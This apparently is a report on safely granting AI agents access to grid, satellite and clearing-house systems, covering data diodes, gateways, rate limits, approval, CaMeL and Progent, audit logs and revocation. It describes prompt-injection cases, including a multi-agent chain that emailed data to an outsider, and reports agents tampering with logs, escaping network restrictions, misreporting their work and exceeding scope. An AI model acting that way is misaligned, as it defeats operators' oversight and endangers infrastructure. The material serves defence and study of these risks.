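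Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised a different danger in September, when he wrote that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks this is unlikely to happen soon, because the best models need huge data centres and few places could host a copy. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on technology risks, replies that an agent could rent computing power from a cloud company. Whoever is right, an agent that has been given access to three sectors wouldn't need to copy itself, because it would run on servers that its operators pay for.

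Evidence is also scarce because failures that cross sectors are hard to observe, as Thapa and colleagues point out. They warn that their source counts measure published research, not how often failures occur. If no agent has yet had operational access to all three sectors, there can be no record of its failures. Without that record, nobody can put a credible number on the risk, but its absence is not evidence of safety.

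### What one system might see first

The same reach could help operators. A system that received anomaly reports from all three control rooms would detect coincidences that each operator misses. In the earlier example, three harmless anomalies occur in the same ten minutes about once every seven years. If a real cross-sector problem occurs once every ten years and the system always detects it, about four in ten of its warnings will be genuine. That is a good rate, since checking a warning requires only three phone calls. Storms would lower the rate because they cause anomalies everywhere at once, but a system with access to weather data could allow for this.

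An AI system that can read data from several sectors could find some problems long before anything fails. In Texas in 2021, utilities unknowingly cut power to gas facilities that power stations needed. A system that could compare the utilities' disconnection plans with a map of the gas network might have found the conflict in advance. A similar comparison could show that a ground station and the grid's backup control centre rely on the same fuel supplier.

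These benefits are plausible, but no one has demonstrated them with an AI agent across these three sectors. An agent can also miss problems in every sector for the same reason, and staff who expect it to warn them may check less carefully.

If the agent acts on what it sees, its response may make matters worse. Thapa and colleagues warn that automated protection systems can reinforce a disturbance through feedback. Suppose an agent detects trouble in the grid and, to protect the clearing house, raises the collateral that power companies must post. The companies then have less cash for fuel, which worsens the trouble in the grid, and the agent raises the collateral again. With only read access, the agent could still warn both control rooms, and their staff could discuss the consequences before changing anything.

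## Limiting what the system can do

An agent that cannot change collateral requirements cannot start the feedback loop between the grid and the clearing house. An operator can restrict that ability with hardware, with software that checks each request, or by having a person approve each request. Hardware is the most dependable because it works the same way whatever the model outputs, but it rules out the most useful work.

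### One-way transfer

A data diode is a device that lets data travel in only one direction. In a common design, an optical fibre connects two machines, with a light source only at the operational end and a detector only at the AI end. The AI system can receive grid measurements, but even a stolen password or a software flaw wouldn't let it send a command back, because its end has no hardware to transmit one.

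Most network protocols require replies, so the operator of a one-way link needs a program on each side. One collects readings from the equipment and sends copies across, and the other stores them for the AI system. The sending program gets no confirmation that a reading arrived. If the link carries 10,000 readings a minute and loses one in 100,000, the AI system misses a reading about every ten minutes and cannot request it again. Sending every reading twice makes such losses very rare, unless a fault lasts long enough to destroy both copies. The sending program should also transmit a regular signal to show that the link works. Otherwise, the AI system may keep reasoning from old measurements after the link fails.

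In December 2025, CISA and its partners recommended push-based transfer without insisting on a diode. An ordinary firewall can also enforce it, if it allows only connections that start inside the OT network. A firewall is usually cheaper than a diode, but replies travel back over the same connection, so a malicious reply might do harm by exploiting a flaw in the sending program. For data that goes on to business networks, the agencies recommend one-way transfer and staging buffers, which are intermediate storage areas that the operator audits.

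A data diode blocks every write and any query that might overload an old controller. It does not keep the outgoing data secret, and staff may still act on the system's bad advice based on that data. It suits an agent that analyzes telemetry or account statements, but an agent that sends telecommands or payments needs another route for them.

People can also bypass a diode. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US government bodies, describes removable media, such as USB sticks, as a significant way for attackers to get into isolated systems. Some industrial devices now have built-in AI and may need an internet connection to work, so a diode elsewhere in the plant would not isolate them. CISA and its partners advise buyers to ask whether a product can run on site without continuous access to the vendor's cloud.

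### Separation by sector

If an agent needs write access, operators can confine it to one sector by running a separate agent in each sector, with its own identity, credential and memory. No single session can then read in one sector and write in another. This removes the six routes from reading in one sector to writing in another that a single agent would have if it could read and write in all three sectors.

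In the earlier example, an outsider's note in a ground station's maintenance records contained an instruction about a payment. The station's agent might still follow the note, but it has no credential for the clearing house. It also can't save the instruction for a later session at the clearing house, because the agent there uses a different memory.

CISA's April guide applies the same idea within one organisation. Under zero trust, a system checks every request, even from users already inside the network. CISA recommends against directly connecting the identity systems of office and operational networks. Intruders who steal credentials from an office network can use shared accounts to move into the operational one, and an agent with one account for several sectors would give them a similar route.

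Agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States have published advice specifically on AI agents, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, placing high-risk agents in separate domains, and dividing work between roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". An operator could use these roles to prevent an agent that reads outside documents from operating equipment.

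When sectors are separated, operators lose the view across them that might have revealed a common problem early. They can keep part of that view if each sector sends anomaly reports, perhaps through a one-way data diode, to a monitoring system with no write permissions.

Separation fails when something reconnects the sectors. CISA lists bridged air gaps, misconfigured virtual networks and overly permissive access rules. A coordinating agent that hands tasks to the other three agents can also reconnect the sectors, because it carries text between them.

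### Brokered writes

A gateway, or broker, lets an agent request a change without holding the credential to make it. The agent fills in fixed fields, such as the site, the setting and the new value. A deterministic program, which always gives the same answer to the same input, then takes these steps:

1. It confirms which agent sent the request and rejects any action that is not on that agent's allowed list.
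2. It checks that the new value lies within a fixed range and is not too far from the present one.
3. It simulates the effect on the whole system, including changes it has already accepted.
4. It makes the change with its own credential and reads back the result.

These checks don't use a language model, so an injected instruction cannot make the gateway approve a command it would otherwise reject. The gateway can also catch commands that are harmless alone but dangerous together. In the earlier example of a district with three power lines, it would let the agent switch off one line but reject a request to switch off a second, because the remaining line would overload.

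In the clearing house example, a gateway would release 30 of the 40 collateral payments, leaving just enough cash for the one o'clock payout, and hold the other ten until more cash came in.

If the gateway simulated both switching requests at once, assuming each time that all three lines were in service, it would approve both. It therefore has to process related requests one at a time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of a similar error, in which a system checks an agent's permissions only at start-up and an attacker later exploits the outdated approval. They recommend checking identity and permission centrally for every request.

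Gateways take a lot of work to maintain, because engineers have to update the simulation whenever the grid changes and add each new kind of action to the list. The simulation also misses whatever its model leaves out, so a grid simulation can show an overloaded line but not a power company about to run out of cash. A false meter reading that misleads the agent may also make the simulation inaccurate, unless the gateway uses separate sensors.

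The gateway holds powerful credentials, so a single gateway for all three sectors would undo the benefit of separation. The gateway also can't protect anything the agent can reach by another path. CISA suggests setting read and write permissions for individual data points inside controllers, which would block a forbidden change even if it bypassed the gateway. Many old controllers can't do this, so their owners have to rely on network segmentation and monitoring.

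### Limits on amount and rate

A gateway can also limit how much an agent changes and how often. Limits on each site are not enough if the agent works at many sites. Suppose the agent may send each site one command every five minutes, and each command may lower the site's power output by up to 10 MW. In an hour, it could send 12 commands and cut 120 MW at one site, or send 600 commands and cut 6,000 MW across 50 sites, without exceeding the limits at any site.

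Continental Europe's grid operators keep enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. The agent could remove 6,000 MW in an hour. The grid would not necessarily collapse, because operators would have time to start other plants and the largest single step, with all 50 sites acting at once, would be 500 MW. But the people who approved the limit of 10 MW per command probably did not realize it would allow a total loss of 6,000 MW.

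The operator therefore also needs a limit on the total. If the agent may change no more than 300 MW in any 60 minutes, it can send 30 full-sized commands an hour instead of 600. Several details decide whether such a limit works:

- **The period has to move with the clock.** If the count restarts at the top of each hour, the agent can change 300 MW at 10:59 and another 300 MW at 11:00.
- **Increases and decreases must not cancel out.** An agent that raises output by 150 MW in the north and lowers it by 150 MW in the south has a net change of zero, but it may overload the lines between them.
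- **The limit has to cover all of the agent's accounts.** With a separate limit for each credential, a second credential doubles the total.
- **The sites need a shared count.** If the counter fails, each gateway can fall back on a fixed share, which is 6 MW an hour for each of the 50 sites.

US securities law already requires brokers to enforce total limits. Under SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight Capital broke, a broker must reject an order that would push a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total of credit or capital. It must also reject orders that are too large or too far from a sensible price, whether individually or over a short period. The broker must make these checks before the order reaches the market, whereas Knight's $2 million limit applied to trades that had already happened.

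The rule also requires the broker, with limited exceptions, to keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer cannot loosen them. An infrastructure operator should likewise keep its limits where the agent can't change them. The SEC lets each broker choose its own thresholds, and a broker sees only the orders that pass through it, so a customer with three brokers can have three separate limits. Similarly, an agent that works for three utilities on the same grid could make more changes in total than any one of them allows, unless the utilities or the grid operator add up its changes.

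Public guidance on AI agents gives little help with setting numerical limits. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious activity, but suggest no values. A grid operator can start by basing its limits on the largest loss the grid can withstand, and a clearing house can start with the cash it can spare that day.

Tight limits may prevent a useful response. If a power plant fails and the grid needs 1,000 MW from batteries within minutes, an agent limited to 300 MW an hour can't provide it. Operators usually leave such fast responses to automatic controls that follow fixed rules and work without the agent.

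### Human approval and two-person rules

CISA and its partners recommend limiting AI's active control of operational equipment without a human in the loop (a person who can intervene before a decision takes effect). Requiring a person's approval can stop mistakes that no rule anticipated. For example, a gateway might accept a switching plan that an experienced operator would reject because a repair crew is still working on the line.

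How well approval works depends on how many requests a person receives. An operator who does nothing else during an eight-hour shift has eight minutes for each of 60 requests but only 30 seconds for each of 960. People who see many harmless requests also get used to accepting them. This approval fatigue is well known in medicine, where a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably right, because many alerts were irrelevant, but a doctor who dismisses irrelevant alerts all day can easily dismiss an important one.

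Repeated requests can wear a person down too. In September 2022, an intruder with a stolen password kept trying to log in to an Uber contractor's account. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, which the contractor did not accept at first but eventually did. An AI agent that resubmits a rejected request could have the same effect by accident, so the gateway should block repeats and send them to someone else for review.

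A warning that the user can dismiss is much weaker than a block. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader also received 711 warnings in a single window. Only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss the window without reading the rest. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in 2024 and criticised the lack of a block that would have rejected the whole order.

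A two-person rule requires two people to authorise the same action. It protects well against one dishonest or careless person, but only if the second really checks. In a 2021 study, Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. When hospital policy required a second nurse to check a dose, one nearly always did, but rarely independently. Usually the first nurse told the second what to expect. These checks led to no fewer errors than checks by one nurse. In a control room, the second person could work out the correct setting before seeing the agent's proposal, which takes longer but makes the check independent.

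The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Their examples include resetting systems, deleting critical records and opening connections that send data out of the network. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. Approval by several agents that run on the same model adds much less protection than it seems to, unless the operator can show that their errors differ. The same applies when one AI proposes an action and another checks it.

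### Permission systems for AI agents

Researchers have also built permission systems into the software around the model, mainly to defend against prompt injection. These systems keep untrusted text away from important decisions. They are closest to the model and partly rely on it, so they are best used in addition to a gateway.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two language models. Suppose a supervisor asks an agent to summarise today's maintenance notes and send the summary to the shift manager. The privileged model sees this request but never the notes. It writes a short program to fetch the notes, have them summarised and send the summary to the manager. The quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary, but it has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks security rules before each tool call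 (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025).

If one note contains an instruction to open breaker 12, the instruction may end up in the summary, but the program has no step that opens a breaker. An injected note can still make the summary misleading or influence choices that the program already contains. For example, if the program opens the breaker when a note reports a fault, a false report will open it. CaMeL also relies on the privileged model to write a sensible program, so it offers less protection against a model that misunderstands the task or has a bad objective.

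The protection can also fail when agents hand work to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database. A coordinator asked a database agent for information on job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The coordinator and the database agent treated the hidden instruction as untrusted data and carried on as planned. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user. The notification agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outsider.

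A coordinating agent that works across sectors is vulnerable if text from one agent becomes an instruction to the next, even when each agent is well protected on its own. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's privileged model never sees the data. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The 0.2% may understate the risk, because an attacker who knows about the weak point would target it.

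**Progent** (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps a single model and checks each of its tool calls against a list of rules. A rule might let the agent change the voltage set-point at site 7 to between 98% and 102% of normal. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that can prove logical statements, compares the new rules with the old ones. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, but a person has to approve any that add permissions, such as permission to open a breaker.

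On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% with every new permission approved automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first rules and every added permission, no attack succeeded. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a user who approves the wrong rule can still let an attack through, and that Progent doesn't stop attacks that only change the agent's text. The second gap matters if operators follow the agent's advice. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people easily make mistakes when writing them by hand.

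Two other teams tested these systems on AgentDojo in papers presenting their own. *AgentSys* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and *SecureClaw* (2026) ran adapted versions of the published software.

| Test | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSys* | None | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| *AgentSys* | CaMeL | 0% | 30.0% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0% (0 of 629) | 29.9% (29 of 97) |
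| *SecureClaw* | Progent | 3.8% (24 of 629) | 60.8% (59 of 97) |

In the first test, CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as it did without CaMeL. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of other agents. Part of the difference probably comes from the models used, because CaMeL needs one that can write a correct program in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their extended version reduced task performance less as models improved, and only modestly for the strongest models. The developers of rival systems also have an interest in unfavourable results for CaMeL.

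Attacks could still succeed even though all 629 in the test failed. Even if the 629 were a random sample of all attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.5%, and real attackers could do better because they choose the methods most likely to work. None of the tasks in AgentDojo involves a grid, a satellite or a clearing house.

### The objection that limits remove the benefit

Operators want an agent because it works quickly and without supervision, so they are likely to object to all these barriers. Shi and colleagues argue that asking a user to approve every tool call takes too much effort and removes the benefit of having an agent. If an agent makes 1,000 requests a day and each check takes two minutes, checking them all takes about 33 hours of staff time a day, probably more than doing the work by hand.

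Most requests may not need a person's approval, though. In the Progent test, only 6% of the proposed rule changes added permissions and so needed approval. Checking 6% of the 1,000 requests would take a person two hours. The share in a control room could be very different, since the test covered office tasks. Still, the calculation shows why operators should reserve human approval for changes that are large, unusual or hard to undo, and let a gateway handle the rest.

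The Five Eyes guidance is much stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They put resilience, reversibility and the containment of risk ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task could be simplified or dropped instead of automated. Taken literally, this advice rules out most of the write access in these examples, including permission to move a voltage set-point within a narrow band.

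That is a reasonable starting point for payments, telecommands and breakers, where one mistake can do serious damage and nobody has published a long record of safe operation by agents. It seems too strict for small, reversible changes behind a well-tested gateway. The agencies allow for looser limits, because they also recommend gradually increasing an agent's access and independence as evidence accumulates, and reducing them after failures.

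Limits that are too tight can also make a system less safe. CISA considers emergency access to operational systems non-negotiable, and warns that staff will find unofficial ways around the controls if temporary access isn't granted in time. It also says that applying office security methods wholesale to operational technology is neither reasonable nor feasible. An operator can address both concerns by giving staff an emergency route that does not depend on the agent or its gateway, and keeping its credentials away from the agent.

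The amount of evidence needed before loosening a limit depends on how low an error rate the operator requires. If an agent makes 300 independent changes without an error, its true error rate is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence), and 3,000 changes without an error lower that bound to 0.1%. At 30 changes a day, 3,000 changes take 100 days. But if they all happened in calm weather, they don't show how the agent behaves in a storm, so the operator should test emergencies separately in a simulator before raising the limits that apply to them.

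## Auditing what the system can reach and what it has done

Before an operator raises an agent's limits because it made 3,000 changes without an error, someone has to confirm that the record is complete and that the agent had no other way to affect the equipment. This takes an entitlement audit, which examines what the agent could do, and an activity audit, which examines what it did. GAO did both at the Treasury. It compared the access officials had approved for an account with the account's actual roles and privileges, then read the logs of its actions.

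An audit of permissions and an audit of activity can each miss what the other finds. A write permission granted by mistake won't appear in the activity logs until someone uses it, and a list of an agent's own permissions won't show that the agent used an engineer's password.

### Tracing permissions to their effects

A permission list shows what an agent may do directly. An auditor can find what it can cause indirectly by drawing a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. The points are agents, credentials, accounts, tools, systems and the changes those systems can make. A link from one point to another means that whoever controls the first can use or influence the second. The auditor marks every point the agent links to, then every point those link to, and continues until there are no new ones. The agent can cause every change marked this way.

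Suppose a utility's agent is permitted only to read grid measurements and open maintenance tickets. A planner used to read each ticket, but in the spring the utility installed a scheduling program that turns every urgent ticket into a switching order.

| Link | How it works | Where the utility records it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to maintenance system | The agent's account may open tickets | The agent's permission list |
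| Maintenance system to scheduling program | The program reads every urgent ticket | The program's settings |
| Scheduling program to control system | The program's credential may send switching orders | The program's permission list |
| Control system to breaker | The order opens the breaker | The control system's configuration |

If the agent opens a ticket that reads "Urgent: isolate line 2", the breaker on line 2 opens. The agent has effective write access to the breaker, but no permission list shows it, because the agent's list ends at tickets and the program's list doesn't include the agent. Nobody changed the agent's permissions in the spring, so a review of permission changes would have found nothing. The utility has to repeat the audit whenever it connects two systems or automates a step.

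Thapa and colleagues describe a similar link in a scenario where a grid operator's AI assistant gives wrong information, a person acts on it, and automated workflows then reuse it.

The auditor should include links that depend on a person, but label them and search the graph twice. The first search follows only automatic links, to find the changes the agent can cause alone, and the second adds the links through people, to find the changes it can cause if somebody agrees. In the example, the path to the breaker ran through the planner before the spring, so only the second search would have found it. After the new program was added, the first search would find it too.

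Searching this way is fast even in a large graph, because the auditor needs to follow each link only once. Suppose every path from the agent passes through ten stages with three possible systems at each, and every system links to all three at the next stage. There are then 59,049 paths but only 84 links. After the search, the auditor can show the engineers one path to each dangerous change.

In the example, the utility could have the scheduling program reject urgent tickets from the agent's account until a planner approves them. An engineer can check the fix by opening an urgent ticket with the agent's credential in a test copy of the system.

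Making the graph complete is harder. PocketOS had not given its agent the token it used to delete the company's data, so a graph of intended permissions would not have included that token. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. An auditor therefore has to search for credentials everywhere the agent can read and add any that still work to the graph.

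The graph may also leave out whole agents, because staff use some without approval or documentation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are actually running, and denying access to any agent or key missing from it. The comparison can reveal unapproved agents (shadow AI), as well as registered agents that no longer run but may still have a working credential.

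Some existing standards could supply part of the graph. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a US government concept paper, lists Next Generation Access Control as one candidate. This standard represents access rules as a single graph of users, objects and their attributes. Engineers would probably still have to add links that are not access rules, such as the link created when the scheduling program acts on urgent tickets.

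### Paths that cross company boundaries

Suppose a contractor runs the maintenance system. When a ticket calls for switching off a line, the system sends an outage notice to large customers nearby. One of them is a ground station, whose software cancels satellite sessions during outages to save battery power. The grid agent can therefore cancel a satellite session.

None of the three organisations can see the whole path on its own. The utility knows that its agent opens tickets, the contractor knows that tickets trigger notices, and the station knows that notices cancel sessions. They also have good reasons not to exchange complete graphs, which would help an attacker and might reveal suppliers' trade secrets.

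A short summary from both the station and the contractor might be enough. The station could disclose that an outage notice can cancel sessions automatically, without naming the satellites or the software. The contractor could disclose that a ticket can trigger a notice. An auditor with both summaries and the agent's permission list could find the path. Because the summaries leave out conditions, such as the station ignoring outages shorter than two hours, some of the paths the auditor finds would be impossible in practice. Checking a false path may take only a phone call, so it is better to include too many links than too few.

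### What a log entry has to hold

An activity audit depends on what someone recorded at the time. The entry below covers the agent's ticket in the stylised example.

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Maintenance agent 7 | Which agent acted |
| Model version | The exact version in use that day | Whether the behaviour changed after an update |
| Person or system it acted for | Shift planner, task 5512 | Who authorised the work |
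| Input | Line 2 measurements; maintenance note 88 | Whether false data or an injected instruction came first |
| Tool call | Open ticket: "Urgent: isolate line 2" | What the agent requested |
| Result | Ticket 3094 created | Whether the system accepted the request |
| Synchronised time | 14:03:12 UTC, accurate to 0.1 seconds | The order of events |

An audit log can easily omit the person or system behind a request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. An investigator could find the cause only if the logs also showed where each request began.

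Small clock errors can make logs show events in the wrong order. Suppose an agent reads an outsider's note at a ground station at 14:00:01 and requests a payment from a clearing house at 14:00:03. If the station's clock is four seconds fast, its log records the reading at 14:00:05. An investigator might then wrongly rule out the note as the cause of the payment. Each log entry should therefore include the clock's likely error.

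Complete logs can be too long for a person to read. If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day and the log stores 100,000 characters of context for each, one day's log has 100 million characters and would take about 1,400 hours to read. Storing only the new text, perhaps 2,000 characters per call, cuts this to about 28 hours.

Auditors can check a random sample instead of every entry, but this mostly finds common problems. If one entry in 1,000 is bad, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one. It makes sense to check every large or irreversible action and sample the rest.

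### Who writes the log, and who can change it

The system that receives an agent's request should record it, because the agent's report of its own actions may be false, as AISI's tests showed. The ticket system records the requests it receives, including any that the agent omits from its report.

The receiving system usually doesn't record what the agent read or who gave it the task, so the auditor needs the agent's log as well. If each request has the same number in both logs, the auditor can match the entries. If the agent's log lists 40 tickets and the maintenance system lists 43, someone else may have used the agent's credential, or the agent may have reached the system by a route its log doesn't cover. If the agent's log has the extra tickets, the requests may have failed, or the agent may have reported work it never did.

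*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs. An agent can also destroy records because someone asks it to. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent installs software updates, and an insider tells it to "clean up the firewall logs" as well. The agent deletes them because its permissions allow it to. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve every request to delete a log before it is carried out.

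A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. Changing one character of the text produces a different code, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same code. The logging software calculates each entry's code from the entry itself and the code before it. For the third entry, this is

*h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂, *e*₃),

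where *H* is the hash function, *e*₃ the entry and *h*₂ the code of the second entry. If an intruder changes "isolate line 2" to "inspect line 2" in the second entry, its code no longer matches, and correcting that code makes the third one wrong.

An intruder who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every code after it. The operator can detect this by sending the newest code and the number of entries to a separate machine every ten minutes. The intruder can then rewrite at most the last ten minutes of entries unnoticed, unless the separate machine is compromised too. An operator can also publish the code. In 1995, the company Surety began printing one each week in the small ads of the *New York Times*, where nobody could alter every copy.

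A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it or reveal an action that was never logged. Comparing the agent's log with the receiving system's log can catch some false or missing entries.

### Matching logs across sectors

An agent that works in three sectors may appear under a different name in each sector's logs, such as "maint-04" at the utility, "ops-assistant" at the ground station and "user 221" at the clearing house. Without a shared identifier, an investigator can't tell that all three are the same agent. The identifier has to name the particular agent, not just its model, because thousands of unrelated customers may use the same model.

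An agent also needs its own identity, separate from the person it works for. NIST warns that an agent running under a user's account can impersonate the user. This undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action so that they can't later deny it. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credential, and linking them to the user or system that operates it.

An agent identifier alone doesn't show which actions belong to the same task. If an agent takes 500 actions a day in each of two sectors, at random times, about 350 pairs of actions a day, one from each sector, will fall within a minute of each other by chance. A task number attached to every request would distinguish related actions from these coincidences. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, which would carry information about the original authorisation along a chain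 of people and agents.

Someone also has to combine the logs. The agent's supplier may already have much of the data, but it has a stake in the outcome of any investigation. An operator in one sector that combined them would see confidential data from the others. A public authority would be more neutral, though it might need a legal power to demand the logs. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* describes a recommendation for central "control towers" to oversee agents within a single government. Competing companies in different sectors would probably be less willing to accept such a centre.

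A combined record would also attract attackers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agent systems already do, because they gather prompts, company data and keys in one place. As with other data combined from several sectors, attackers could learn more from the record than from any one operator's log, including how long each control room takes to react.

The operators could reduce this danger by keeping the full logs themselves and sending a central body only the time of each action and a coded task number. They would produce the codes with a shared secret key, because an outsider could otherwise guess task numbers and check them against the codes. If the same code appeared in three sectors within two minutes, the central body could ask the operators to compare their full entries. The times would still reveal when each operator was busy, so the central record would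 need protection too.

Deleting old log entries would limit the damage from a leak, but investigators may still need them much later. GAO, for example, published its Treasury findings more than a year after the access. A central body could delete its coded entries after a few months if the operators kept their own logs for several years.

### Standards and guidance so far

Standards for such audits are still at an early stage. Booth and colleagues ask companies and researchers for help with basic questions, including how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, how to connect each action to a human authorisation, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources. The paper, published in February 2026, received over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

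*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page for a project at NCCoE, NIST's cyber security centre, offers a summary of the responses to the project's concept paper. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the page's current term for AI.) The project is meant to produce a practical guide with a working example built from commercial products. It was still open for comments in mid-November.

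That guide may not cover the hardest cross-sector cases. Booth and colleagues limit the first stage to agents inside an organisation and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. The possible examples they give are office work, security analysis and software development. Methods for identifying agents and recording their actions may well work in a control room too, but someone would have to test them with its old equipment and strict time limits.

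The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is more detailed about why accountability fails. Agents can start other agents and pass work along chains that operators don't see. Each agent may have only part of the log, and tools may act outside the area that the operator monitors. The agencies recommend:

- a unified log of all exchanges between agents;
- a readable record of every tool call and its result;
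- independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs;
- alerts when an agent's behaviour differs from its stated intention.

The agencies also advise operators to save storage space without losing critical information, but leave them to decide what is critical. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that organisations should be able to see an agent's interactions with other systems throughout a task. CISA and its partners had already warned infrastructure operators that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be difficult to produce, even where regulations require one.

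There is little public evidence of how many operators keep such records. The expert who doubted that most utilities could reconstruct an AI system's actions was giving an opinion and did not cite a survey. The inventories that New York has ordered from its utilities should show where they use AI, but may not show what they log.

### Causes and untested conditions

Even a complete log may not be enough to explain why a model acted. It can show that an agent read a maintenance note and then opened an urgent ticket, but the agent might have opened the ticket anyway. An investigator can test this by removing the note and running the task again. One run proves little, however, because models don't always respond to the same input in the same way. If a model takes a harmful action in 2% of runs, there is a 36% chance that the action won't occur in any of 50 runs.

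The reasoning a model writes before it acts is useful evidence, but it may leave out the real cause of the action. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked for cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases. Newer models may do better or worse, so an auditor shouldn't treat written reasoning as proof of guilt or innocence.

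METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, says finding the causes of such behaviour requires much more than logs. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A utility that rents a model from a supplier can keep its own transcripts, but it would need the developer's help to search the training data.

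A log also covers only the model versions and conditions that the operator has already used. In AISI's September simulation, for example, newer models sometimes completed out-of-scope attacks that an older model never completed. A year of clean logs from one version is therefore weak evidence of how the next will behave. If an entitlement audit finds an unintended path to a breaker, the utility should remove that path even if the agent has never used it.

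## Withdrawing access

A utility can choose a quiet time to remove an unused path to a breaker, but if an agent is already sending wrong commands, staff have to withdraw its access while it is still running. Revocation, which makes a credential or permission invalid before it would have expired, is only part of withdrawing access. Open sessions, copies of the key and queued commands can all remain after the credential is revoked.

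### From the alert to the last command

Suppose a utility's agent starts lowering voltage set-points that it should leave alone. To stop it, staff go through six steps:

1. They detect the problem, perhaps because an alarm sounds or a gateway rejects an unusual request.
2. Someone with the authority to stop the agent decides to do so.
3. They invalidate the agent's credential, so that it cannot log in again.
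4. They end its open sessions, because many systems check a credential only at login.
5. They do the same for every copy of the credential and for every sub-agent, meaning any other agent that this one has started.
6. They confirm the result by trying the old credential and looking for new commands in the control system's log.

Deciding whether to withdraw access can easily be the slowest step, because stopping an agent that is working properly has drawbacks too. An operator can speed up the decision by agreeing in advance that staff will suspend the agent first and investigate afterwards. If staff disable the agent's account instead of deleting it, a false alarm only interrupts the agent's work until they enable the account again.

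In August, OpenAI adopted a rule for pausing the training and testing of its stronger models after a security alert. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the alert points to a serious security violation, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The automatic switch for stopping the run did not work, and staff stopped it by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

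A shut-off also has to work when other systems have failed. *Securing agentic AI in OT and critical infrastructure*, an article by Atos, a company that sells security services, warns against a kill switch that depends on the pathway it is supposed to control. If the stop command travels through a gateway that an intruder has taken over, the intruder can discard it. Staff therefore need a second way to stop the agent, such as disconnecting its network port.

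### What each kind of credential allows

| Credential | How the operator withdraws it | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Password or static key | Change or delete it on every system that accepts it | When the last system has the change |
| Certificate | Add its serial number to the issuer's revocation list | When each device next downloads the list |
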